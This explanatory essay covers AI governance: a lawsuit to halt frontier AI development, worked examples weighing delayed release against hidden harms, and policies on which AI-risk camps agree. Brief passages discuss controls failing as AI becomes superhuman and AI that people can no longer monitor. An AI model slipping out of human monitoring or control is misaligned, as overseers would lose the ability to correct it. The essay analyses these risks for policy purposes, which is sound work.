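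On 12 November, non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. It seeks what people who fear rapid self-improvement want through an existing institution, the courts, and unlike the accord, it could produce an order that companies must obey. But the order would bind only the five defendants, so developers in China could continue, and people could keep using existing models.

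### When one obstacle delays both a benefit and a harm

Suppose a hospital alarm would save 100 lives a year if it works, but has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would cause 300 deaths before anyone noticed. Releasing it at once saves 20 lives on average in the first year (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). A year-long review that catches any fault saves no lives that year, so the delay does more harm than good. The review is better if the chance of a fault is above one in four.

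In this example, changing the bottleneck does more good than keeping or removing it. A three-month trial in a tenth of hospitals, followed by general release if it goes well, saves about 56 lives in the first year, provided that three months is long enough to reveal the fault.

Small trials offer much less protection when a single user could do great damage. A model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help someone make a dangerous virus, and releasing it to even a tenth of the public would be reckless. Limiting training would delay both uses. Giving the full model only to vetted laboratories would preserve more of the benefit, but this safeguard fails if someone steals the model or another developer releases a similar one. The case for intervening at AI developers is therefore strongest for irreversible harms and weakest for ordinary mistakes that a hospital or insurer can find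 and correct.

### Measures that several accounts support

In July 2025 a workshop brought together people from both sides to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find few. A joint statement later published in Asterisk lists policies that both sides support. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people with the technical knowledge to follow AI's progress and spread. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers.

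These measures make sense under several accounts because they provide information early enough to act on it. An auditor inside an AI laboratory might notice that AI has begun to speed up research sharply. Officials who track how AI spreads could learn which uses fail in practice and warn a regulator before a poor design becomes standard. Wider participation would also help, since nurses and claims staff see failures that the laboratory's tests miss.

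Both groups would also keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They agree that developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values and expectations, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. However, *AI 2027* holds that it might make sense to hand over important decisions in the future, once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe. It also predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those controls.

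Both groups think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it against threats such as cyberattacks, and neither wants to obstruct ordinary use. Both fear rapid improvement in secret. A policy could therefore require laboratories to report signs of self-improvement without restricting, for example, a hospital's use of AI to draft letters.

The agreement mainly covers the period before AI can do virtually everything people can. When they signed it, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for that point. Their group now forecasts much earlier dates, so its members see less time for measures that work slowly, such as training government experts.

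Disclosure also doesn't determine how to respond to a worrying report. A company or country that stopped alone might fall behind. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper, that building arrangements for people to live with AI and keep meaningful control depends on having enough stability between rival powers. Governments and laboratories could at least agree on a response in advance, for example to pause the use of AI for research if several auditors found that people could no longer monitor it.
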